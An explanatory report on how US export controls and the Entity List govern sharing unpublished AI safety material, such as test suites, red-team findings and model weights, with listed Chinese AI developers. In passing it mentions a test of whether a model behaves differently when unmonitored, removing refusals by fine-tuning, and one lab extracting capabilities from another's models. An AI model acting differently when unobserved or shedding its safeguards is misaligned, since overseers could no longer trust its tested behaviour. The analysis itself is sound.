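# The US Entity List, Chinese AI Companies and the Exchange of AI Safety Knowledge

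## What the Entity List does and why it matters for AI safety contact

The Entity List is a US government list of foreign companies, universities, agencies and people. Anyone who wants to send them certain goods, software or technical information needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, publishes the list. It includes several Chinese AI developers, including SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Zhipu AI.

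A hypothetical safety researcher in California has written a suite of tests that measures whether a language model behaves differently when a prompt suggests that nobody is monitoring it. The suite contains a few hundred prompts, code that scores the answers, and notes on interpreting the scores. She has not published it, because a model trained on the prompts could pass without being any safer. An engineer at Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that builds large language models, asks her for a copy. On January 15, 2025, she could most likely have emailed it without asking anybody. The next day, a rule in the Federal Register (2025) added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List. She then needed a license to send Zhipu anything subject to US export rules, and BIS would review her application under a presumption of denial, meaning it would expect to refuse unless she gave it good reason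 to approve.

### What BIS regulates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting commercial and dual-use (both civilian and military) goods, software and technology. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover nearly everything located in the United States, nearly everything of US origin wherever it is now, and some foreign products that contain enough controlled US material or are made with certain US technology. These items are "subject to the EAR", which means that BIS can require a license for them but does not necessarily do so.

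BIS puts the more sensitive of these items on the Commerce Control List, which includes commodities, software and technology (eCFR, *The Commerce Control List*). "Technology" here means only information needed to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99. Most everyday products are EAR99, and they can usually be sent to China without a license. A set of prompts and scoring scripts would probably be EAR99 too, though a sender has to check.

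A license requirement for a listed firm applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so sending an item through a third party does not avoid it. If the researcher emails her suite from California to Beijing, that is an export. If a colleague in Singapore who already has a copy forwards it to Beijing, that is a reexport. If a Chinese university lawfully receives the suite and then gives it to Zhipu, that is an in-country transfer, because the end user changes within the same foreign country. BIS also counts passing on technology in conversation as a release, and showing source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export".

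A license exception is a standing permission to export something that would otherwise need an individual license. Exporters often rely on these exceptions, but can almost never use them for exports to listed firms.

### What a listing changes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about organizations that might divert goods to nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programs. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) say the grounds for listing later expanded to activities subject to State Department sanctions, and then to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Section 744.11 of the EAR, *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk of ...*, includes the protection of human rights among those interests. The standard of proof is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific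 facts. A firm can be listed without having broken US export law or even handled a US product.

The main effect is on EAR99 items. Section 744.16 adds the requirements of each Entity List entry to those of the control list, and Zhipu's entry covers all items subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. So a file that could go to most companies in Beijing without any paperwork needs a license when Zhipu is the recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the same effect in its rules on software keys, the codes that unlock a program. If a customer could receive a program without a license and is then added to the Entity List, both the program and any later keys for it need a license from then on.

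The rule that listed Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear and minerals organizations from the List. Exporters had needed a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, but afterwards needed one only for certain nuclear uses. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS removed them partly because doing so would reduce barriers to joint research and to cooperation in science and technology. BIS was writing about energy and minerals, and about a friendly government, so one shouldn't read too much into this, but it did officially acknowledge that a listing gets in the way of joint research.

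Some entries are narrower than Zhipu's and cover only part of the control list. Some prominent Chinese developers are not on the List at all. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but that the Trump administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. While that lasts, the researcher could need a license to send her suite to Zhipu but not to DeepSeek.

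### Permitted dealings and red flags

The List restricts the movement of items but leaves people free to deal with a listed firm in other ways. BIS confirms in its FAQs that US companies can have dealings with listed entities. A US company may buy from a listed firm, and BIS has no authority over imports. The EAR do not in themselves prohibit a bank from wiring the firm money. The researcher may phone the engineer at Zhipu, appear on a panel with him and read his papers, as long as she does not pass him technology or software that needs a license.

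But the same answer adds that transactions "of any nature" with listed entities carry a red flag. In export control, a red flag is a circumstance suggesting that a transaction could end in a violation, and an exporter should look into it before going ahead. BIS applies the term, for instance, to a customer who shares an address with a listed firm or whose name nearly matches one on the List. For the researcher, that would mean working out whether anything subject to the EAR will change hands and where it will end up. She would be unwise to skip this step, because the EAR treat awareness that something is highly probable as a form of knowledge, and anyone who knowingly finances or services an unlawful export commits a violation too.

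The red flag therefore applies more broadly than the license requirement. Someone who only wants to talk to Zhipu about risk needs no license, yet BIS still recommends caution. A large company with export lawyers can probably handle that, but a small nonprofit or university lab may think it seems easier to drop the conversation.

Loose descriptions of the rule probably make this worse. Carter and Crumpler (2019), in *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*, wrote about the October 2019 listing of 28 Chinese organizations, including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. They correctly explain that a listing does not automatically bar business, and that companies need a license to export products or software that the EAR cover. A few lines later they say that companies must obtain licenses "before doing business with them", which is much broader than the actual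 rule. If specialists can make this mistake, so can a university compliance office. When Zhipu joined the List, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would affect business confidence and cross-border cooperation. That was a forecast, made one day after the listing took effect, but a listing could plausibly discourage even contact that the rule permits.

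### Other US lists of Chinese companies

Other US lists also name Chinese companies and are easy to confuse with the Entity List. One is the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List* (Jamison, 2026) reported that the June 2026 version had 188 names, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. The designation imposes no sanctions and creates no BIS license requirement, so it doesn't change the terms on which the researcher could send her tests to Alibaba. Still, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026), Alibaba and Baidu strongly rejected the label, and Chinese technology companies feared damage to their reputations and tougher measures to come.

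The table compares the main lists. For those kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), it follows the FAQs and section 744.1 of the EAR, where BIS summarizes its controls on particular recipients.

| List | Kept by | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS | Nobody may send a listed party the items that its entry covers without a license. |
| Denied Persons List | BIS | Nobody may deal with a named party, which has lost its export privileges, in ways that its denial order rules out. |
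| Unverified List | BIS | An exporter may not proceed before resolving a red flag, which arises because BIS could not carry out a check on how the recipient uses US items. |
| Military End-User List | BIS | Nobody may send a listed Chinese party the items in a particular annex to the EAR without a license. |
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List | Treasury | Americans may not deal with a named party without the Treasury's permission, and must freeze any of its property that they hold. |
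| Chinese military companies list | Pentagon | The department may not contract with listed firms or, from 2027, acquire their products and services through third parties. |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Americans may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of listed firms. |

Only the SDN List comes close to a general ban on dealings. A company can be on several of these lists at once, and the sender then has to follow all the rules that apply.

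### Kinds of safety contact

Safety exchange is contact that aims to reduce the risks of AI systems. For example, researchers and officials hold policy talks, companies make public commitments about how they will test their models, and scientists read each other's published research. None of this has to involve transferring anything that BIS controls.

Other forms of contact are more technical. A lab might share unpublished evaluations, like the suite in the example. It might report a vulnerability, such as a way around another developer's safeguards, or an incident in which a model did damage. Two labs might also run joint experiments, exchanging code, data and unfinished results for months. Such contact is likely to be more useful to an engineer at Zhipu than a panel discussion, because it deals with the working details of real models. For the same reason, it is more likely to include software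 or technology subject to the EAR. The license requirement therefore most affects the exchanges that could change how a listed firm builds and tests its systems.

### The order of questions

Someone who wants to send safety material to a Chinese developer can work through four questions in order, because an early answer often makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. Is the material subject to the EAR? If it isn't, the sender has no obligations under the EAR, and it makes no difference whether the recipient is on the Entity List. Published work drops out here. So, usually, would a test suite that a British team wrote in London without US code. An unpublished suite from California does not drop out so easily.

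2. Who receives it? The requirement applies when a listed firm is a party to the transaction, whether as purchaser, intermediary, final recipient or end user. Subsidiaries with their own legal identity are for now mostly outside it. BIS issued an Affiliates Rule in 2025 to bring in companies that listed parties own by half or more, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule on hold through January 10, 2027.

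3. Does an exemption apply? License exceptions are little help. The main one that section 744.16 preserves concerns the safety of civil aviation, and only for listed Indian and Pakistani entities. More promising are the provisions that put certain activities outside the EAR altogether, such as some work on technical standards.

4. Is a license obtainable? A researcher who gets this far has to apply, and presumption of denial is the most common review policy for listed firms. BIS does have discretion. After it listed the telecommunications company Huawei, it issued a general license for several broad categories of transactions, and Carter and Crumpler note that much of Huawei's business with US companies went on as before. Nothing obliges BIS to do the same for AI safety work.

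## Which Chinese AI companies are listed, and on what terms

BIS has listed Chinese AI companies for two main reasons. In 2019 and 2020 it listed makers of face and voice recognition for their part in the repression of Muslims in China's Xinjiang region. Since 2023 it has mostly listed AI developers and research bodies for helping China's military. Exporters face nearly the same license requirement for both groups, but the reason for a listing probably affects how easily a company could get off the List and what an exporter could say in favor of a license.

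### How a company gets onto the List, and off it

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the List. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury where appropriate. Commerce chairs it. *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the procedure. Any member department can propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal, unless all members agree to postpone. Adding a company takes a majority vote. The committee also decides what the entry will cover and how BIS will review license applications. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal to a separate interagency committee, then to a review board, and finally to the President.

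The committee doesn't need much evidence to list a company. The "reasonable cause to believe" standard covers both past conduct and a significant risk of future conduct. In *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives five examples of conduct that can justify a listing, including supporting terrorism, supplying conventional weapons and obstructing a BIS check on how a company uses US goods. Neither AI research nor surveillance is among the five, but BIS calls the examples illustrative, so the committee can list companies for other conduct, as it did with the AI companies.

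A company has no right to a hearing before BIS lists it. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can publish a listing as a final rule without giving notice or inviting comments. It may also publish little about its reasons, which in Zhipu's case take up one sentence.

A short grace period covers goods in transit. When BIS listed Zhipu, shipments already aboard a carrier on January 16, 2025 could still go ahead without a license until February 18. Two labs halfway through exchanging code and results would probably have gained nothing from this, because anything they had not yet sent was not in transit.

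Getting off the List is harder. A listed company can ask the committee's chair to remove or change its entry. The request must be in writing and, according to an FAQ from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in English, with a basis for the change. BIS can remove a company that has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. But the committee must agree unanimously, so a single department can block a removal. The other departments can then escalate the matter to higher bodies, which do not need unanimity. The company cannot appeal under the EAR.

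The committee also reviews the List every year, according to another FAQ from the Bureau of Industry and Security, so a company could in principle be removed without requesting it.

The difficulty of making a case for removal depends partly on why BIS listed the company. A firm listed over surveillance could try to show that police in Xinjiang no longer use its products. Zhipu would have to show that its research does not help the Chinese military, without knowing which research BIS had in mind. Diplomacy can also matter. When BIS removed the three Indian organizations in January 2025, it acted on information received through the removal procedure, but the reasons it gave in the Federal Register were mostly about the US partnership with India. A Chinese AI company is currently unlikely to get that kind of help.

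### The Xinjiang listings

On October 9, 2019, BIS added 28 Chinese organizations to the Entity List. Twenty were police bodies: the regional public security bureau in Xinjiang, 18 local bureaus and a police college. The other eight were companies. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu were known for face recognition and iFlytek for speech recognition, while Hikvision and Dahua made surveillance cameras. The last two were Xiamen Meiya Pico and Yixin Science and Technology.

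In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the committee called all 28 entities "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in the Chinese authorities' mass detention and electronic surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, chiefly Uighurs and Kazakhs. It found that the police were engaging in activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and the companies were enabling those activities. It did not say what any particular company had done.

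Exporters need a license to send anything subject to the EAR to any of the 28 entities, and they cannot use license exceptions. BIS reviews applications case by case for items under eight codes on the Commerce Control List and for certain protective goods. It applies a "presumption of denial" to all other items.

The eight control list codes are 1A004.c, 1A004.d, 1A995, 1A999.a, 1D003, 2A983, 2D983 and 2E983. They cover detection and protective equipment, such as chemical and biological agent detectors, radiation monitors and explosives detectors, along with some related software and technology. The protective goods are EAR99 items that guard against chemical or biological agents and are either medical products or consumer products packaged for retail sale or personal use. BIS presumably did not want to stop anyone, including the police forces it had just listed, from screening luggage for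 bombs.

AI safety material seems unlikely to fit any of these eight codes. Three of them can cover files, since the letter D marks software and E marks technology, but only files for detection equipment. The California researcher's test suite is unrelated to such equipment, so an application to send it to SenseTime would face the presumption of denial.

In July 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, BIS also extended case-by-case review to items "necessary to detect, identify and treat infectious disease" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*, 2020). This category looks slightly more promising, because some AI developers test whether their models would help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and a sender could argue that such a test qualifies. The argument seems weak, though, because the test measures what a model will tell its users and does not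 detect or treat disease. Some of these tests also contain sensitive biological detail, which could make BIS less willing to approve them.

The July 2020 change applied to 37 entries, made up of the 28 from 2019 and nine that BIS had added on June 5, 2020, also over Xinjiang. The nine include CloudWalk, another face recognition company, and smaller firms in the same business, such as Intellifusion and SenseNets. By then BIS had also changed the name in SenseTime's entry from "Sense Time" in the 2019 rule to "Beijing Sensetime Technology Development Co., Ltd." in the 2020 rule. The exact legal name matters when a sender has to work out which parts of a corporate group an entry covers.

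SenseTime and iFlytek have since started building large language models too. A researcher who wanted to send iFlytek's language model team an unpublished way around the model's safeguards would therefore have to deal with a restriction that BIS imposed in 2019 for reasons unrelated to language models.

### The military listings

BIS added 4Paradigm, which provides AI technology, and Inspur Group, which provides cloud computing and big data services, to the Entity List on March 2, 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Rule amending the Export Administration Regulations by updating the Entity List* names both companies. The rule added 37 entities. According to *BIS adds 37 entities to Entity List* (2023), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, 18 of them were Chinese entities that BIS listed for acquiring or trying to acquire US-origin items for China's military modernization, and for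 supplying or trying to supply a sanctioned entity in Iran.

BIS listed Zhipu on January 16, 2025, on different grounds. It found that Zhipu and nine related companies advance China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It did not name a military customer or project, or accuse Zhipu of buying American goods for the armed forces.

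The grounds for Zhipu's listing make safety exchange harder, because a safety collaboration with the company would itself be about advanced AI research. Someone applying to send a test suite to a company listed over surveillance can at least argue that the suite has no use in surveillance. It is harder to argue that a test suite for language models is unrelated to Zhipu's work on language models. The applicant would have to make a finer distinction, between research that makes a model more capable and research that makes it safer, and BIS may not accept it.

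Zhipu's terms are also slightly stricter, because the presumption of denial applies to everything, with no separate treatment for protective or medical goods. This makes no practical difference for AI safety material.

Zhipu replied on January 15, after the notice became public but before it took effect. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* has the full statement in English and Chinese. The company strongly opposed the decision and said it "lacks factual basis". It described its origins in research at Tsinghua University in Beijing and listed its models, including GLM-130B, which it released as open source in 2022. It said the listing would not materially affect its business because it had all the core technology for large models itself. It also promised to keep taking part in global AI competition while "adhering to the highest safety standards". Eight months earlier, it had signed a set of international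 safety commitments in Seoul.

The statement doesn't specifically answer the accusation of military work, though an accusation without specifics is hard to rebut. Its claim about business effects is plausible, but it was also what customers and investors would have wanted to hear. The claim also has little bearing on safety contact, because a company can do well commercially while missing out on unpublished tests and warnings from American labs.

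The Federal Register entries have no "footnote 4" designation, although Geopolitechs reported that Zhipu's does. That designation would extend the license requirement to certain items that companies make outside the United States using US technology. A British or Singaporean lab should be careful about relying on secondhand summaries of the listing, since the Geopolitechs report makes the rule look broader than it is.

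Six of Zhipu's nine related companies have "Zhipu" in their names. One of the other three, Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology, has an address in the rule three floors below Zhipu's. Lingxin has the same name as a start-up that grew out of a Tsinghua research group on conversational AI. Members of that group wrote some of the early safety benchmarks for Chinese language models. The two seem likely to be the same company, though the rule does not confirm it. If so, BIS has listed a firm with close ties to some of the people in China whom a foreign safety researcher would most want to talk to.

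Two months after listing Zhipu, BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. According to BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), both had acquired or tried to acquire US-origin items in support of military modernization, and had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes. Both do have the footnote 4 designation. According to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, BAAI objected strongly and said it was shocked that BIS would list a private, nonprofit scientific institution.

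The same rule added six subsidiaries of Inspur Group for helping the group develop supercomputers for military use. BIS reviews license applications for these subsidiaries under a "policy of denial", which is stricter than a presumption of denial and leaves applicants very little room to argue for an exception. Inspur matters less here than BAAI because an American safety lab is more likely to want to work with a research institute than a server maker.

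The table covers the main AI entries from 2019, 2020 and 2025. 4Paradigm and Inspur Group itself are also on the Entity List but not in the table. For every entry in the table, the license requirement covers all items subject to the EAR.

| Firm | Date of listing | Stated ground | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Yitu | October 9, 2019 | Enabling repression and surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for certain detection and protective goods and, since July 2020, for items against infectious disease |
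| CloudWalk | June 5, 2020 | Involvement in the repression in Xinjiang | Same as for the 2019 group |
| Zhipu and nine related companies | January 16, 2025 | Advancing military modernization through AI research | Presumption of denial |
| BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology | March 25, 2025 | Acquiring or trying to acquire US items for military modernization; developing AI models and chips for defense | Presumption of denial |
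| Six Inspur subsidiaries | March 25, 2025 | Contributing to supercomputers for military use | Policy of denial |

### DeepSeek and other companies that are not listed

Several of China's best-known AI developers are not on the List, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are, however, on the Pentagon's separate list of military companies. A sender should still search the current List each time, because BIS can add a name without warning.

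DeepSeek is not on the list. The committee decided in 2025 to add it and the memory chip maker CXMT but has not published the decision, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, a June 2026 Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Reuters also reported that at least 75 Chinese entities in advanced chip production, chipmaking equipment and AI modeling had gone through the committee, so other AI developers may also be awaiting listing.

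A senior State Department official had already told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced US chips. In 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs had run a campaign to extract capabilities from its Claude models to improve their own. It is not clear how much any of this influenced the committee, which voted before Anthropic's report.

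A company can be approved for the List without appearing there, partly because of how decisions are published. Once the committee has made a final decision, BIS must draft the change, and the member departments do not need to review it again before publication. But Supplement No. 5 sets no deadline for publishing it. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, which also chairs the committee, so Commerce can in effect delay publishing a decision that the departments have already made together.

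Sources told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. Reuters also reported that, as of June 2026, BIS had posted no additions from any country since October 2025. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the longest gap in more than a decade. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay, but said that it uses the Entity List and other tools every day.

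Critics see the delay as a security problem. Luck thought it was probably letting American technology reach adversaries, and Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, complained that trade policy was overshadowing a critical national security tool. The Chinese government objects to the List itself. Responding to the news about DeepSeek, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said China had consistently opposed using export controls to suppress Chinese companies (Global Times, *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek*, 2026).

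The List is a poor guide to which companies worry the US government. The committee approved listing both Zhipu and DeepSeek, but BIS published Zhipu's listing in the last days of the Biden administration, while DeepSeek's has been held up by the trade negotiations that followed. If the committee had taken up Zhipu a year later, its listing might well be waiting too, and an American lab could still send it EAR99 test suites without a license.

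No listing of DeepSeek was publicly known by early December 2026, and the US and China were still extending their trade truce for short periods. In November, BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule by two months. China did the same that day with its suspension of trade and investment bans on certain US companies, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The hold on DeepSeek has no announced end date. But if relations worsened, BIS could probably list the company very quickly, because the committee has already voted and BIS does not have to give notice.

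Under section 744.11, BIS can also tell a particular exporter, without listing anyone, that it needs a license to send certain items to a certain party. BIS can do this orally at first if written notice follows within two working days. An American lab planning a long project with an unlisted Chinese developer should probably allow for either a listing or such a notice. For example, the two could agree at the start on what happens to a joint experiment if one side comes to need a license to send further results.

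## What kinds of safety information the license requirement covers

The California researcher first has to find out whether her material is subject to the EAR. Safety information is not a commodity, so BIS can regulate who receives it only if it counts as software or technology.

### Technology and software

BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, defines technology as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can take any form, including speech. "Development" covers every stage before serial production, including design research and prototype testing. "Production" includes inspection, testing and quality assurance. AI safety work consists largely of testing, so much of the information it produces can meet the definition, even if the people doing the work never build a model.

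Software is a collection of one or more programs. A program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, or that can be converted into a form it can execute. The researcher's scoring scripts are clearly software. Her prompts probably aren't software, but they may well be technology, as information necessary for testing a model.

Section 734.3 of BIS's *Part 734* excludes published material and a few other categories, such as "non-proprietary system descriptions", from the EAR. A note adds that information outside the definition of technology is also not subject to the EAR, so secrecy alone doesn't bring information under the rules. For example, a confidential memo on whether governments should license AI developers can go to Zhipu, because nobody needs it to build or run anything.

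A safety purpose doesn't exempt information from the rules either. According to a note in the glossary, changing the design of an existing item creates a new item, and the technology for the modified design is technology for developing or producing that new item. A method for teaching a model to refuse questions about nerve agents fits this description, just as a method for teaching it to write better code does.

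The word "necessary" leaves the most room for argument, since an engineer can usually find another way to do something. BIS gives more guidance on a related word, "required". In its example, BIS controls a product only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. With techniques A, B and C, a manufacturer can make the product run at 399 MHz, and adding D and E lets it run at 400. Only D and E are "required" for the controlled product. The example is less helpful for a suite of safety tests, which is probably EAR99 and has no performance threshold to measure against. A sender who relies on a very strict reading of "necessary" takes a risk.

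### Opinions, estimates and recipes

Opinions, forecasts and descriptions of a lab's governance are usually not technology. For example, the researcher might tell Zhipu's engineer that developers should test open models more strictly, or that she puts the chance of a serious AI-assisted biological attack this decade at 2 percent. She might also explain who at her lab can stop a release and how the board hears about incidents. This information might change what the engineer decides to build, but he couldn't use it to build, test or repair a model.

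The reasons behind an estimate can include technology even if the estimate itself does not. Suppose the engineer asks why she said 2 percent and not 0.2 percent. She explains that her team fine-tuned a model to remove its refusals and then measured how much it helped novices, and she gives him the unpublished training settings. Her answer now includes instructions for removing a model's refusals, and those instructions are probably technology.

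An unpublished training recipe usually counts as technology because an engineer can use it to develop a model. An evaluation harness, which runs tests on a model and records the answers, is software. The code of a classifier that screens requests for harmful content is also software, but the classifier's learned parameters are probably technology.

Most AI safety information is unlikely to be on the Commerce Control List. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow and aimed at niche, closed-weight AI. Information sent to Zhipu may still need a license, however, because the company's Entity List entry also covers EAR99 items, which are subject to the export regulations but not listed on the Commerce Control List.

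### Six kinds of safety material

BIS does not appear to have published classifications for most AI safety material, so the answers in this table are interpretations of the general definitions, except where they draw on BIS's treatment of some model weights. They apply to unpublished material from the United States.

| Material | Likely treatment | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: a company's policy on which risks it tests for and when it would hold back a model | Mostly outside the EAR, but detailed test procedures in an annex may be technology | Fairly firm for the policy, open for the annex |
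| Red-team finding: a weakness that somebody found by attacking a model on purpose | Depends on the detail | Open |
| Benchmark with hidden answers | Scoring code is software; the answers are probably technology | Firm for the code, open for the answers |
| Interpretability code: programs for examining a model's internal workings | Software | Firm |
| Fine-tuning method for refusals | Technology | Fairly firm |
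| Closed model weights | Technology | Fairly firm, because BIS put some weights in a technology category |

Red-team findings are the hardest to place. Telling Zhipu that its model explains how to make a poison when a user asks in verse conveys a fact about the model's behavior. That seems too thin to be technology. Then again, an engineer cannot fix a fault he doesn't know about, and the definition includes both maintenance and repair. A full report with the prompts, a diagnosis and a proposed fix looks much more like technology. (The EAR treat some reports of security flaws separately.)

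For the benchmark, the researcher may be able to avoid the problem by keeping the answers in California, having Zhipu send her its model's responses, and returning only a score. A score of 71 percent is unlikely to count as technology, but a list of the failed questions with an explanation of each failure is closer to an engineering report. Zhipu would learn less from a score alone, but the answers would stay out of anyone's training data.

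Interpretability code is easier to classify than the findings made with it. A general observation about how neural networks store facts is probably not technology, because it seems unlikely to be necessary for developing any particular item. An unpublished map of the components that control refusals in a particular American model is more likely to be technology, because it could help someone modify that model.

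A sender who wants certainty can ask BIS to classify her material or give an advisory opinion. BIS can tell her which controls apply if the EAR cover the material, but under section 734.3 she may not rely on either response as a determination that they do.

### Closed model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and can often remove its refusals by fine-tuning. A model is "closed" if its developer does not share the weights.

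In January 2025, BIS issued a rule called the AI Diffusion Framework. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston 2025) explains that the rule created a control list entry, 4E091, for model weights, which BIS had not previously controlled. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only the very largest models reach. The "E" in the entry's number means that it covers technology, so BIS evidently does not regard weights as software.

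In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it, but the announcement did not itself remove the rule from the regulations. As of August 17, 2026, Part 734 still extended 4E091 to weights produced abroad with certain advanced US-controlled computing equipment, including fine-tuned or compressed versions of those weights.

The status of 4E091 makes little difference for listed firms. Closed weights on a server in California are subject to the EAR because they are in the United States. If they are not on the control list, they are presumably EAR99, which Zhipu's entry covers. An American lab would therefore probably need a license to send Zhipu the weights of even a small unpublished safety classifier.

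The Commerce Department went much further in June 2026 by using export controls against two Anthropic models. The company had just released Fable 5 widely but limited the more advanced Mythos 5 to a small group because of cybersecurity fears, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), a Chinese report on Bloomberg's story, gives its main terms. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to export, reexport or transfer either model to any destination or to a "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but cited a law on civilian technology that foreign militaries could use for intelligence.

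Anthropic shut off both models for all customers that evening. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The Washington think tank R Street's critique, *The Fable Fiasco*, points out that cloud services do not ask for users' nationality at registration and that users can easily disguise their location. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and, AP reported, objected that the government had not specified its concerns.

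The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Analyses in Lawfare and Just Security, two sites that cover national security law, traced the order to the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the EAR. Both pointed to BIS's power to notify a single exporter privately through an "is informed" letter. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the Just Security analysis.

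Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). Foreign nationals therefore no longer face this restriction, but Commerce has shown that it can restrict a closed model overnight, whatever happens to 4E091.

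### Hosted models, advice and passwords

A company that offers a model through a website or a programming interface keeps the weights on its own servers. The user sends a question and gets an answer, and it is unclear whether the company has exported anything.

In advisory opinions on cloud computing from 2009 onward, BIS said that a provider does not export software merely by letting customers use it on the provider's servers. No copy of the program moves, so the provider is selling a service. These opinions were about ordinary cloud computing, and BIS might not apply them unchanged to an advanced AI model. The June letter adds to that doubt, because Lutnick wrote about exporting the models and Anthropic took this to include letting foreigners use them.

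An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog examines whether such use is a "release", the EAR's term for revealing technology or source code to someone. A company releases each output to the user who receives it, but the letter controlled the models themselves and did not specify which outputs were a concern. Commerce may have meant the outputs that foreigners could obtain, but according to the essay, BIS has said that potential access is not a release. Commerce could in principle have avoided the problem by putting the models on the control list. The June dispute ended without settling how the EAR treat hosted access in general.

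Under BIS's definition, letting a foreign person inspect an item is a release if the inspection reveals technology or source code. The researcher can use this test for smaller projects. Suppose she puts her evaluation suite on a server and lets Zhipu's engineer submit a model for testing. He probably receives no technology if he sees only a score. But showing him the prompts or the scoring code on the web page is probably a release, even if he can't download anything.

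There is no general ban on advising a listed firm. Allen and Goldston describe separate "services controls", which restrict what Americans do even when no controlled item is involved, but these apply to particular activities, such as supporting weapons of mass destruction or the production of advanced chips in China. Part 734 also mentions support for certain military-intelligence uses and users. The researcher could read Zhipu's test plan and tell the engineer that it neglects long conversations. If she then explained her unpublished method for testing them, she would probably be releasing technology, even without sending a file.

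Sharing a password can also require a license. Under BIS's rules, storing unclassified files abroad is not an export if they are protected by strong end-to-end encryption and the sender doesn't intentionally keep them in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The researcher could therefore keep an encrypted copy of her suite on a server in Ireland. But if she gave Zhipu's engineer the password, knowing that he would open the files, she would need the same authorization as for sending them to him.

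### Go-betweens in Britain and Singapore

A British or Singaporean institute that acts as an intermediary between American labs and listed firms can freely share its own safety work, as long as that work falls outside the EAR. If it forwards the California researcher's suite to Zhipu, however, that is a reexport and needs a license. If she sent the suite to London knowing that the institute would forward it, she needed a license too, because Zhipu was the intended recipient.

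Meeting in a neutral country also changes little. An American who explains an unpublished technique to Zhipu's engineer at a workshop in Singapore releases technology just as she would in California. The workshop's organizers can safely book the room and write the agenda, but they should check where the slides came from before emailing them to participants.

For foreign-made material with some American content, BIS applies a "de minimis" rule, which ignores small amounts of controlled US content. For China the limit is generally 25 percent of the foreign product's value, and for a few countries, such as Iran, it is 10 percent. If a London institute builds a testing program worth $100,000 that contains $20,000 of controlled American software, the share is 20 percent and the program is not subject to the EAR on this ground. If it contained $30,000 of that software, the program would be subject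 to the EAR.

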